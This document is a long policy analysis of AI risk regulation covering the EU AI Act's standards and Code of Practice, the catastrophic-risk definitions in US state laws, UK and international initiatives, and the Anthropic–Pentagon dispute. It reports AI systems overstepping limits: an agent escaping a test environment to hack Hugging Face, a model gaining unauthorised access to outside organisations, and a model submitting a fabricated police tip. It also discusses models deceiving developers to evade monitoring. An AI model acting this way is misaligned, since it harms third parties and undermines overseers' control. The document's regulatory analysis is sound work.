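The court ruled in 2024 that the public has an overriding interest in free access to harmonised standards. The Commission takes the ruling to cover only standards already in the Official Journal, and refuses to release drafts and minutes because it says their release would harm CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests.

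The Commission answered the charge of industry dominance by citing a questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of JTC 21's experts. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the Commission has no official statistics on participation, and an "independent" might be a consultant with corporate clients, a tie the complaint called for people to disclose.

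Taking part also requires time and money. ETUC (2026) told standards officials that only "professional" standardisers can afford it. National bodies hold the votes, and ETUC does not have 34 experts to lobby 34 of them. ETUC says its formal right to give an opinion has "limited teeth". On average, the EU gives ETUC €366,000 a year and the consumer body ANEC €1.37 million, but this funding has to cover all their standards work, including AI.

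The European Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026, finding no maladministration (*How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026). She accepted that the Commission reviews the substance of standards before approving them and was working to involve civil society more. She also encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies for greater transparency.

The Commission can reject a standard that fails to meet the Act's requirements, but its review may not cover the hardest choices. If the standard meets the requirements, the Commission cannot change its technical content, and a maximum gap between two groups' error rates could be treated as technical content. It might be better for the committee to decide how to measure the gap and for elected politicians to decide how large it may be. That would take longer in parliament, and politicians may be glad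 to avoid the question.

### The Code of Practice, a faster route

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which began to apply in August 2025. The EU had a Code of Practice written for these rules instead of waiting for standards. Thirteen independent experts led the drafting, which began in autumn 2024, and about a thousand participants commented. The Commission published the Code on 10 July 2025, after missing the legal deadline of 2 May. The process took less than ten months, compared with 41 months from the first request for standards to the first harmonised standard.

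The Code's drafters were faster partly because they needed no national ballots and could choose the wording themselves after reading the objections. Developers can use the Code to demonstrate compliance, but it has less legal force than a harmonised standard because following it does not bring a presumption of conformity. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that refuses must show another way that it complies with the Act.

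The Code's safety and security chapter applies to models with "systemic risk". The Act, as passed in 2024, presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Every signatory must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The chapter gives structure to several ideas that companies' own frameworks leave vague. The examples in the last column are hypothetical.

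| Term | What a signatory must do | Example for biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Risk tiers | Set measurable levels based on what a model can do, including at least one that the model has not reached | In a trial, novices with the model complete under 10% of dangerous tasks (tier 1), 10% to 20% (tier 2) or more than 20% (tier 3) |
| Acceptance criteria | Explain how the tiers determine whether a risk is acceptable, and leave a safety margin | Tier 3 is unacceptable. With a margin of five percentage points, a result of 18% counts as tier 3 |
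| Safety mitigations | Keep the risk acceptable, even when people attack the safeguards | Filtered training data, refusal training, output filters, access for vetted users first |
| Security mitigations | Protect the model from theft by outsiders and insiders | Strict limits on who can copy the model's weights |

A signatory may go ahead with a model only if it judges the risks acceptable. This requirement addresses some of Stelling and colleagues' criticisms of companies' frameworks, such as the lack of measurable thresholds and the heavy use of "may consider". The Code standardises the argument a developer has to make, but each signatory still sets its own tiers and makes the first decision about what level of risk is acceptable. One developer could put the top tier at 20% of dangerous tasks and another at 40%, and both could follow the Code if they justified their choices to the AI Office.

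Even the parts of the Code about organisation need interpretation. Under Commitment 8, developers must assign responsibility for risk oversight (supervising the process), risk ownership (managing each risk), risk support and monitoring (helping and watching the people who manage risks), and risk assurance (checking whether it all works). The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) is devoted to interpreting this one commitment. It analyses the ordinary meaning of the words, the surrounding law and the purpose of the rules, compares the result with other safety-critical industries, and ends with a checklist. The Code had been public for 15 months by then, and because it was written quickly, some of the work of defining its terms was left until later.

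By August 2025 the signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

The bank gets only indirect protection from these rules. The Code covers only the most severe risks of the developer's model. The high-risk rules will cover the loan system from December 2027. The customer service agent that promised a false refund probably falls under neither, so the bank's main duty under the Act for that agent is to make sure customers know they are talking to a machine.

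### The first enforcement

The Commission gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models in August 2026. It used that power the same month to demand information from leading developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. On 11 September a Commission spokesman said it could also "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, describes a recall as the Act's most severe remedy and notes that the Commission had not previously mentioned it publicly in connection with specific incidents.

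Two of those incidents happened in the summer. An OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies volunteered documents, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a report by Euronews. In November the Commission also asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, adds that the Commission asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

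The Commission may not have the power to act on the answers. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents. One difficulty is that the Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. If an agent breaks out of a test and attacks another company, its developer could argue that the model was still in development. The Commission could reply that an attack on an outside organisation is no longer a test. The Code also has developers report serious incidents, but this duty is of limited use if nobody agrees whether the law applied at the time.

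The AI Office also depends heavily on what developers tell it. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, three civil society groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament and several researchers, asked EU leaders to follow up the information requests with evaluations, fines and, if necessary, removal of models from the market. They pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations, and wanted the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results independently. Without that ability, the AI Office could check whether a developer has defined its risk tiers properly, but would have to rely on the developer to say which tier a model is in.

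## "Catastrophic risk" and reportable incidents in US state law

California, New York and Illinois set numerical thresholds for what counts as severe risk, while the EU's Code leaves each developer to decide how much severe risk is acceptable. The three states define a "catastrophic risk" as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident involving a frontier model. New York and Illinois copied California's definition almost word for word.

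### How California's wording spread

An early version of California's bill set the threshold for catastrophic risk at more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The law enacted on 29 September 2025, the State of California's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), lowers the first threshold to more than 50 people and counts serious injuries as well as deaths. Other late changes loosened the bill's requirements. A later California State Assembly analysis lists new exemptions, simpler duties for developers with less than $500 million in revenue, and a narrower set of reportable incidents.

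New York's legislature had passed a different bill, the RAISE Act. Governor Kathy Hochul reportedly threatened to veto it or replace its whole text with California's, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*. She and the bill's sponsor, Alex Bores, agreed to use much of California's text and keep several of New York's provisions. Hochul signed the act in December 2025, and an amendment then made the agreed changes. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeals the original article and replaces it with one based on California's definitions. The amendment also cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

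Illinois followed on 6 July 2026 with SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* calls the shared template a de facto national standard, since developers release their models nationwide. So far only California's law is in force, and New York's and Illinois's take effect on 1 January 2027.

The three legislatures agree on 50 people because two of them started from the same text, not because each studied the question separately. Their agreement is therefore no evidence that 50 is the right number.

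### The definition, clause by clause

To count as catastrophic, a risk has to meet every condition in this table.

| Condition | What the laws require | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | The risk is foreseeable and material | A far-fetched scenario does not count |
| Source | A developer's development, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model | A model that the developer uses only internally can count |
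| Contribution | The developer's activity would "materially contribute" to the harm | A terrorist can share the blame |
| Scale | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage | 30 deaths and 25 serious injuries count, but 50 deaths alone do not |
| Concentration | The harm comes from a single incident | 60 deaths in unrelated events do not count |
| Cause | The model does one of three listed things | See below |

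The three causes are:

- giving expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user

The words about human oversight can determine whether an attack fits the definition. If a criminal directs a model step by step through an attack on a hospital's network and 60 patients die, the developer could argue that the attack doesn't fit because the criminal was supervising the model. The same attack would fit if an agent carried it out alone, even though the developer's safeguards might have failed equally badly in both cases.

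The list omits mass manipulation, which the EU's Code requires every signatory to assess. Davis Wright Tremaine's summary includes "fraud" among the causes, but the laws use the narrower phrase "theft by false pretense". For example, a model that tricked people into staying home on election day would not have stolen anything from them.

The laws also exclude some risks that would otherwise qualify. Information does not count if people can already get it in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model. A developer could rely on this exclusion if its model repeated a page from a chemistry textbook, but would have a weaker case if the model combined fragments from 40 papers into a working recipe. The laws also exclude lawful activity of the federal government, and harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute. A fall in share prices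 is not property damage, so an AI-run attack that destroys $200 million of equipment and cuts the victim's market value by $5 billion counts as $200 million of damage.

Whether a company has duties also depends on training compute and revenue. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, ten times the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk. The total includes later modifications, so a model that takes 0.9 × 10²⁶ operations to train and another 0.2 × 10²⁶ to fine-tune qualifies. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had combined revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year.

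Every frontier developer must report critical incidents and publish basic facts about each new model. Only large frontier developers must also publish a safety framework, summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from internal use. The bank has no duties under these laws because it rents its model and does not train models on this scale.

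### Where the three laws differ

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
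| Independent audit | No | No | Every year from 2028 |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | No | Yes, with monthly updates to the employee |
| Ownership statement filed with the state | No | Every two years | Every year |

All three also require a developer to alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if a critical incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

The deadlines differ in both length and starting point. California's 15 days run from the day the developer discovers the incident. In New York and Illinois, the 72 hours can start once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. A company that suspects an incident on 1 March and confirms it on 20 March might have until 4 April to report it in California, but its report could have been due by 4 March in the other two states.

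Even the copied passages vary a little. California and Illinois require a framework to describe how the developer "approaches" ten topics, such as thresholds and cybersecurity, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" them. A framework full of phrases like "may consider" would be harder to defend in New York.

The audit is Illinois's largest addition. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argued that California would have to rely on "media reports, whistleblower tips, and suspicions of the California Attorney General" to find violations. From 2028, a large developer in Illinois must hire an outside auditor each year and show it unredacted documents. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer cannot make the fee depend on the result. The auditor reports whether the company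 has substantially complied, describes any material deviations and assesses its internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

The audit Illinois requires makes it easier to find developers who break their own commitments, but it does little about weak commitments. The law requires a framework to contain thresholds but lets the developer choose them. If one company requires its filters to stop 99% of expert attacks and another requires 80%, both can pass the audit by following their own frameworks. The audit is therefore similar to the certificate Australia once proposed, which would have checked a bank's agent against the bank's own limit.

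### Accepting a federal standard instead

Each state lets a developer follow a federal standard in place of some state duties, if the state has designated that standard as adequate. California and New York allow this only for incident reporting. Illinois allows it for the whole act, but the federal standard must also match the state's approach to catastrophic risk and require independent audits at least as strict as the state's. In all three states, a developer that chooses the federal standard but fails to meet it violates state law.

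If Congress required developers to report incidents within ten days but did not require audits, California could accept the standard because its own deadline is 15 days. New York probably could not, because its deadline is 72 hours. Illinois could refuse because of both the deadline and the lack of required audits. If Congress shortened the deadline to 72 hours, New York could accept the standard too, but Illinois would still have a reason to refuse because audits would not be required.

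### What counts as a reportable incident

In the three states, a "critical safety incident" is any of four events:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm.
3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or injury.
4. A frontier model deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such behaviour don't count.

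Stealing a model's weights is not a critical safety incident if nobody has yet been hurt. This is strange for a law meant to warn the government of emerging risks, since the thieves could use the model a year later. Only the fourth category of incident gives early warning. The gap comes from a late amendment in California that limited some categories to cases of actual harm, and the other states then copied that limit.

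The EU has a broader definition for a different group of systems. *Article 73* of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report a "serious incident". The Act defines this as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Providers usually have 15 days to report, but only ten for a death and two for a disruption of infrastructure or a widespread infringement. The duty was originally due to start on 2 August 2026, before the omnibus postponed the high-risk rules. In its *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), the European Commission describes early warning as one aim of the duty.

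If the bank's loan system refuses 200 creditworthy people from one minority, the EU could treat the result as a serious incident because discrimination can breach fundamental rights. Illinois would not count such refusals as a critical safety incident, however many there were.

Under a separate EU duty, providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk must report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay", and the Commission has published a template for these reports, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The Code of Practice adds deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* describes how AI agents filled a German wiki, an event that did not fit cleanly into either category. OpenAI confirmed its role and said it was "past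 time" to define standards for reporting such behaviour.

OpenAI published its own voluntary scheme, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, on 16 September 2026, along with six reports of "unexpected or concerning model behavior" from the previous six months. Reports under the scheme are based on what the model did, whereas the state and EU definitions are mostly based on the damage. OpenAI can therefore publish near misses, but it also decides what is concerning enough to publish.

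### The false tip in Philadelphia

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic was running an automated test in which Claude Haiku 4.5 made up and carried out example tasks on randomly selected webpages. One page was about an unsolved murder and had a police tip form. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" near the scene, although the page did not describe a suspect.

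Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, make purchases or submit anything destructive. These instructions were a guardrail in the loose sense, but they did not rule out submitting forms. A technical block on sending data to outside websites would have closed that gap.

Police1's *AI model submits false tip on Philadelphia Police unsolved homicide case* (2026) reported that a spam filter caught the tip before it reached detectives. Anthropic disclosed the incident publicly on 9 October, and the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

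| Definition | Would it require a report? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| California, "critical safety incident" | No | Nobody was hurt, and the model misled the police, not its developer |
| New York and Illinois, same term | No | Same definition, and neither law had taken effect |
| EU, "serious incident" with a high-risk system | Almost certainly not | A developer's test on a US website is not a high-risk use on the EU market |
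| EU, general-purpose models | Probably not | The tip did no serious harm |
| OpenAI's framework | It would probably qualify for disclosure if the model were OpenAI's | The behaviour was unexpected and concerning, but the scheme is voluntary and does not cover Anthropic |

Under the state laws, a model must count as a frontier model before any incident involving it has to be reported. Haiku is the smallest of Anthropic's main model lines. If training it took less than 10²⁶ operations, California would not have required a report even if somebody had died.

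Suppose the tip had reached detectives, and an officer had injured an innocent man during an arrest. The states would require a report only if Anthropic had lost control of a frontier model, and none of the three laws defines "loss of control". Anthropic could argue that the model did its assigned task and broke none of its instructions. A prosecutor could reply that nobody at Anthropic wanted it to invent a witness. Both readings seem reasonable, which is a problem because the term determines whether a company must report the incident to the government within 72 hours.

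A shorter deadline would not have fully resolved the police's complaint. The period starts only when the developer discovers the incident or has good reason to believe it happened, so a company that monitors its tests poorly has longer to report. Large developers must describe in their frameworks how they identify critical incidents, and an Illinois auditor could check whether they follow those descriptions. But a false tip that hurts nobody is not a critical incident, so the check might not cover it.

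I would not conclude that every odd form submission belongs in a 72-hour report.

 Agencies would drown in them. A quarterly list of less serious events, with a common format, would have captured the tip at little cost.

### The price of identical wording

Copying lets a developer write one framework and one incident procedure, then adjust the details for each state. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* goes further and covers both California's law and the EU's Code. Copying also helps small states, which can adopt a tested text without hiring their own specialists. Connecticut has used the same computing and revenue thresholds in a whistleblower protection law, according to WSGR Data Advisor, a law firm's publication.

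Common definitions should also make the states' figures comparable. California must publish its first yearly summary of incidents by January 2027, New York in 2028 and Illinois in 2029. However, the summaries will be anonymous, and a developer may have to report the same incident to all three states. If each state lists one case of a model deceiving its developer, readers may not know whether there were three cases or one.

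A gap in California's text is now a gap in three laws. The clearest example is harm that builds up slowly. An AI agent running without supervision could steal $400 from each of three million people. The $1.2 billion total is over the limit if the thefts are a single incident, but each theft is far below it if they are separate incidents. None of the laws defines "single incident". Chatbots that each contribute to a few deaths a year would stay outside the definition however long the deaths continued.

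The computing threshold will probably become outdated sooner than the casualty figure. If developers get three times as much out of each operation every year, a model that needed 2 × 10²⁶ operations last year could be matched this year with about 0.7 × 10²⁶. The new model would be just as capable but would not legally be a frontier model. If it deceived its developer's monitors, California would encourage a report but not require one.

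California's lawmakers expected the computing threshold to become outdated. By 1 January 2027, and every year after, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". It must prefer definitions that are simple, that outsiders can verify and that developers can apply before training begins. Those criteria favour computing thresholds over tests of ability, because a developer cannot test a model before training it. One option would be to keep the computing threshold as an early trigger and also cover any model that later shows dangerous abilities on a set test.

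The department can only recommend changes, so the legislature would have to enact them. An earlier version of the bill would have let the attorney general update the definition of a "large developer" directly. If California changes its threshold, its definition will differ from those of New York and Illinois until they pass amendments of their own. Their agencies are not due to publish recommendations until 2028 and 2029.

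### Congress and the states

Congress has not passed a comparable law. President Trump signed an order aimed at overriding state AI laws a week before Hochul signed the RAISE Act (Axios, *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill*, 2025). His order of 2 June 2026 gave several federal departments a more active role in AI risks but kept companies' cooperation voluntary. By July 2026, the federal government had not challenged California's or New York's law. WSGR Data Advisor wrote that Illinois's law might be more vulnerable to a challenge because of its audit requirement.

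If Congress passed a law overriding state rules, its effect would depend heavily on its wording. A clause overriding state laws "on catastrophic risk from frontier models" would displace most of the three acts and leave other state AI laws in place. A clause overriding laws "relating to the safety of AI models" might also displace rules on chatbots for children. Either clause would make Illinois's conditions for accepting a federal standard irrelevant, because a state cannot require audits under a law that Congress has overridden.

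## Who decides what risk is acceptable: the UK, the Paris Call and the UN

The UK, unlike California, New York and Illinois, has no law on frontier models and no number that defines severe risk. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a House of Commons report published on 18 November, lists ten gaps in the UK's AI safety framework. The first is "missing definitions of acceptable harms and risk thresholds". The guardrails in the report's title are mostly legal powers and duties.

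### Why definitions come first

The committee wants British businesses and public services to adopt AI, and argues that they won't if people don't trust it. AI agents have recently broken out of test environments, entered government systems and bypassed safeguards, which has damaged that trust. The committee therefore treats managing the risks as a condition of economic growth. It wants the government to define the harms and decide which risks are acceptable, and says that ministers, who answer to Parliament, must ultimately make these decisions, with researchers advising them.

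Putting this gap first makes sense because the other nine are hard to close without it.

| Gap | What a definition would have to settle |
|---|---|
| Legal powers to get access to models | Which models are risky enough to justify compulsory access |
| Independent verification of safety claims | What level of safety the verifier checks for |
| Controls on training, containment and internal use | How dangerous a model must be before the rules reach inside the company |
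| Safety evidence before release | How much risk the evidence has to rule out |
| Compulsory incident reporting | Which events count |
| Power to restrict or halt deployment | What level of risk triggers it |
| Safeguards for irreversible release | How much stricter to be when nobody can recall the model |
| Liability and redress | Which harms entitle people to compensation |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Which concerns an employee can safely raise |

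The committee also recommends a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm. That duty has the same problem, since no developer can prevent every harm, and a court would need to know which harms the law covers.

The committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026) describes a hearing on 13 October at which former OpenAI and Anthropic employees described the safety concerns that led them to leave. Representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind responded the same day, followed by government officials. The House ordered the report to be printed four weeks later. The report also cites a warning from the head of MI5, the domestic security service, that hostile groups are interested in using AI for attacks and biological weapons.

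This evidence makes a good case that developers do not fully control their models, but it reveals much less about how much risk the public would accept. Rough (2026), in *AI safety*, a briefing for MPs, notes continuing disagreement even about what the risks are, how likely they are and how best to reduce them.

### An estimate does not set the limit

Suppose government testers conclude that a new model adds a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an attack that kills 50,000 people. That is five expected deaths a year. Suppose the model also speeds up medical research enough to save 20 lives a year. Going by expected deaths alone, the government should allow it.

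A minister could still reasonably refuse. Losing 50,000 people at once could overwhelm hospitals and public order in a way that scattered deaths do not. The estimate might also be wrong by a factor of ten, which would bring the expected deaths to 50 and reverse the answer. More testing could narrow that uncertainty, but the minister would still have to decide whether to let people use the model in the meantime.

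The risks and benefits also fall on different people. An attack could kill people who never used the model, while most of the revenue goes to a company abroad. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) found that risks to rights are particularly acute for groups that already face disadvantage, including Black and minority ethnic people. It also argued that developers have too much freedom to pass liability to deployers, who are often less able to spot or prevent harm. Under a contract that did this, the bank would pay for its agent's false promise of a refund even if a fault in the model caused it.

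It is fair to object to leaving the decision to ministers, because they know less about the models than developers do and have their own reasons to want growth. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee quotes estimates that AI could add up to £38 billion a year to British output. That figure assumes 1.3 percentage points of extra productivity growth, the top of the estimated range. The bottom, 0.4 points, would be worth about £12 billion. Neither figure measures what Britain would lose by restricting the most dangerous models, because much of the gain would presumably come from ordinary office uses.

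A limit written into an act could also go out of date, and the committee wants regulation to become more flexible. Parliament could set a numerical limit, like those in aviation and nuclear power, and let a specialist body keep updating the tests. The same division of work would suit the EU's standard on bias. The choice of limit would still be political, but voters would know who was responsible for it.

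### What the AI Security Institute can do

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), founded in 2023, tests new models before and after release, but it depends on developers' cooperation. Rowe reported in *MPs on AI* that, before the 2024 general election, another committee of MPs found the institute had been unable to test some developers' models before release, despite an agreement at the November 2023 summit. The MPs asked the next government to name the companies that had refused.

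The 2026 committee calls AISI's work invaluable but points out that AISI is not a regulator. Voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that AISI will see a model before release or hear about an incident, or that anyone will act when AISI and a company disagree about a model's safety.

For example, AISI might find that novices can complete 18% of the dangerous tasks in a trial with a model's help, while the developer finds 9% in its own trial and has a policy that sets the limit at 10%. AISI can explain its result to the company and warn ministers, but it cannot order a third trial or delay the release. Legal powers alone would not fully solve this. A regulator that halted the release would have to show a court why 18% was too much, and without a threshold in law it could cite little except its own judgement.

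AISI does have influence. Its directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, wrote *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) on 29 November, and Burnham published it the next day. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), AISI warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that no reliable proof exists that they will work for more powerful systems. This limits testers as well as developers, because a legal right to inspect a model would not give AISI the missing proof that its safeguards will hold.

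### The government's four guardrails

The governing Labour Party promised in its 2024 manifesto to regulate the companies building the most powerful models. According to Rough, it has not introduced such a law. It obtained powers to make regulations on AI safety, mainly aimed at illegal AI-generated content, but had not used them by October 2026.

Pressure grew after OpenAI's agents escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face. On 4 September, the chair of the House of Commons science committee asked in a letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient. On 23 September, Narayan (2026), the minister for AI, told the business committee in a letter that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

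Burnham went further on 30 November, 12 days after the committee's report. This was not a formal reply, but it covered much of the same ground. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four "guardrails" for an international agreement:

1. AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
2. Developers are open about the risks and report incidents quickly.
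3. Independent experts can check whether developers are managing the risks.
4. AI is a force for good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The second and third aims match two of the gaps the committee identified, incident reporting and independent verification, and the first covers part of what it wants on containment and the power to stop. None of the four defines an acceptable risk. "Quickly" could mean 72 hours or 15 days, the deadlines in different US states. Read literally, the fourth would rule out releasing any capable open-weight model, because anybody can download one. Burnham probably did not intend that.

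*Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) is a transcript of the exchange. Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee, welcomed the principles and said they echoed many of those in the committee's report. Burnham called them the start of a conversation about "global guardrails", so that "we are all talking the same language". He also suggested that the independent experts might work inside the AI companies.

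The government backed the statement with money and a new cabinet committee on AI, which Burnham will chair. The Budget added £500 million for several purposes, including cyber defence and testing frontier models. AISI still has no power to make developers hand over a model.

Most of the most advanced AI models come from companies in the US and China, outside the UK's jurisdiction. Parliament could set a risk limit for models sold in Britain, but could hardly enforce it on experiments in a Californian laboratory. Burnham therefore wants the G20 group of large economies to agree a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency in 2027.

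### Who signed the Paris Call

France had already tried to get an international agreement. President Emmanuel Macron hosted a meeting on 9 November 2026 that produced the Paris Call. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, lists the signatories:

- **Countries:** France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain
- **Companies:** OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral, Hugging Face, Cohere, Black Forest Labs, Domyn, Sakana AI and Synthesia

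The US, China, Google and Meta did not sign, and the UK is not among the six countries that did. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions.

The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) gives the signatories' reasons: no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone, and developers need a clear and predictable set of rules. Its first commitment is to create a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, with shared technical standards and testing tools. The Dutch government published the same text on Government.nl as the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026).

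The Call promises shutdown mechanisms, shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate". It sets no deadlines and no common risk limits, and the French safety group CeSIA says it lacks teeth. Macron said participants had backed independent public assessments of advanced models, according to Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities* (2026). The Call's wording is weaker, because a company that lets outsiders test two of its five models can say that testing the other three was not appropriate.

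A company's refusal to sign is hard to interpret, and signatures are a poor measure of how strict a text is. Meta had rejected the EU's Code of Practice in 2025 over legal uncertainty, but that objection hardly applies to this declaration, which has no legal force. Google signed the Code, which asks for much more, but did not sign the declaration.

### Agreeing on the method

The Call's plan for shared testing tools builds on work that national institutes have already begun. In November 2024 the American, British and Singaporean institutes jointly tested Meta's Llama 3.1 model. They found that small differences in method could change the results.

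Suppose a model has a 10% chance of completing a dangerous task on any one try. An institute that allows a single try will report 10%. Another that allows five independent tries and counts any success will report 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. Both measurements are correct, but under a 20% limit the model would pass in the first institute's country and fail in the second's.

The institutes can fix this by publishing their settings and agreeing on the number of tries. Five tries is probably the more realistic choice, because an attacker can usually try again. The institutes should then get roughly the same figure. Their governments must still decide whether 41% is acceptable, and the EU's Code leaves even that decision to each developer, based on its own acceptance criteria.

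### Is vague wording worth it?

Diplomats can argue that wide agreement requires vague wording, and that countries can fill in the details later. At the AI summit in Paris in February 2025, 58 countries including China signed a declaration calling for "open", "inclusive" and "ethical" AI, according to The Brussels Times' *58 countries, excluding the United States, agree on open, ethical AI* (2025). Only six countries signed the more specific Paris Call. This fits the argument, but the comparison is rough because the declaration came from a full summit and the Paris Call from a meeting of about 50 people.

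Vagueness can also lead countries to reject an agreement. RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter* records that the UK refused to sign the 2025 declaration partly because it offered too little practical clarity on global governance. The Paris Call set no risk limits, but the US and China still did not join.

The results of earlier promises are better evidence. The promise companies made at Seoul in 2024 to publish safety frameworks was loose, but anyone could see who had published one, and critics could score the frameworks. The earlier agreement on testing before release was less successful because AISI could not force a company to hand over its model. A loose promise can therefore be useful if it includes one step that outsiders can check. The Paris signatories could, for instance, have made "where appropriate" harder to abuse by agreeing to publish a yearly list of the models they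 had not submitted to outside testing, with reasons.

In September, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked for a shared understanding of when more powerful systems need stronger safeguards, and warned that isolated, unverifiable voluntary pauses would not solve the problem, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). On 23 November, he called on countries to develop a global framework within a year, backed by independent oversight.

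A year is very little time for 193 member states to reach agreement, given that ISO needs almost three years to add 17 terms to a vocabulary. They might agree on a definition of a serious incident and a duty to report it. Agreeing on a numerical limit on risk would be much harder, because the same limit would have different benefits and drawbacks for a country that hopes to lead in AI and one that only buys it.

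## The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over usage limits

British MPs want ministers to decide which AI risks are acceptable. In the United States, Anthropic and the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense) fought over a similar question in 2026. Anthropic would not let the Department use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. The Department wanted the law to be the only limit. When Anthropic refused these terms, the government declared the company a risk to national security.

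The guardrails in dispute were usage restrictions, which are contract terms that forbid a customer to use a product in certain ways.

### How the talks broke down

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. They had apparently not seen its restrictions as a danger, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Department gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million over two years. Anthropic's terms for military users were already looser than its ordinary ones. They permitted offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but always excluded the two disputed uses.

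In autumn 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two. On 9 January 2026, the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services.

Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Otherwise, the Department would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, because the designation implies that Claude is too dangerous to use, while invoking the Act implies that the Department needs it.

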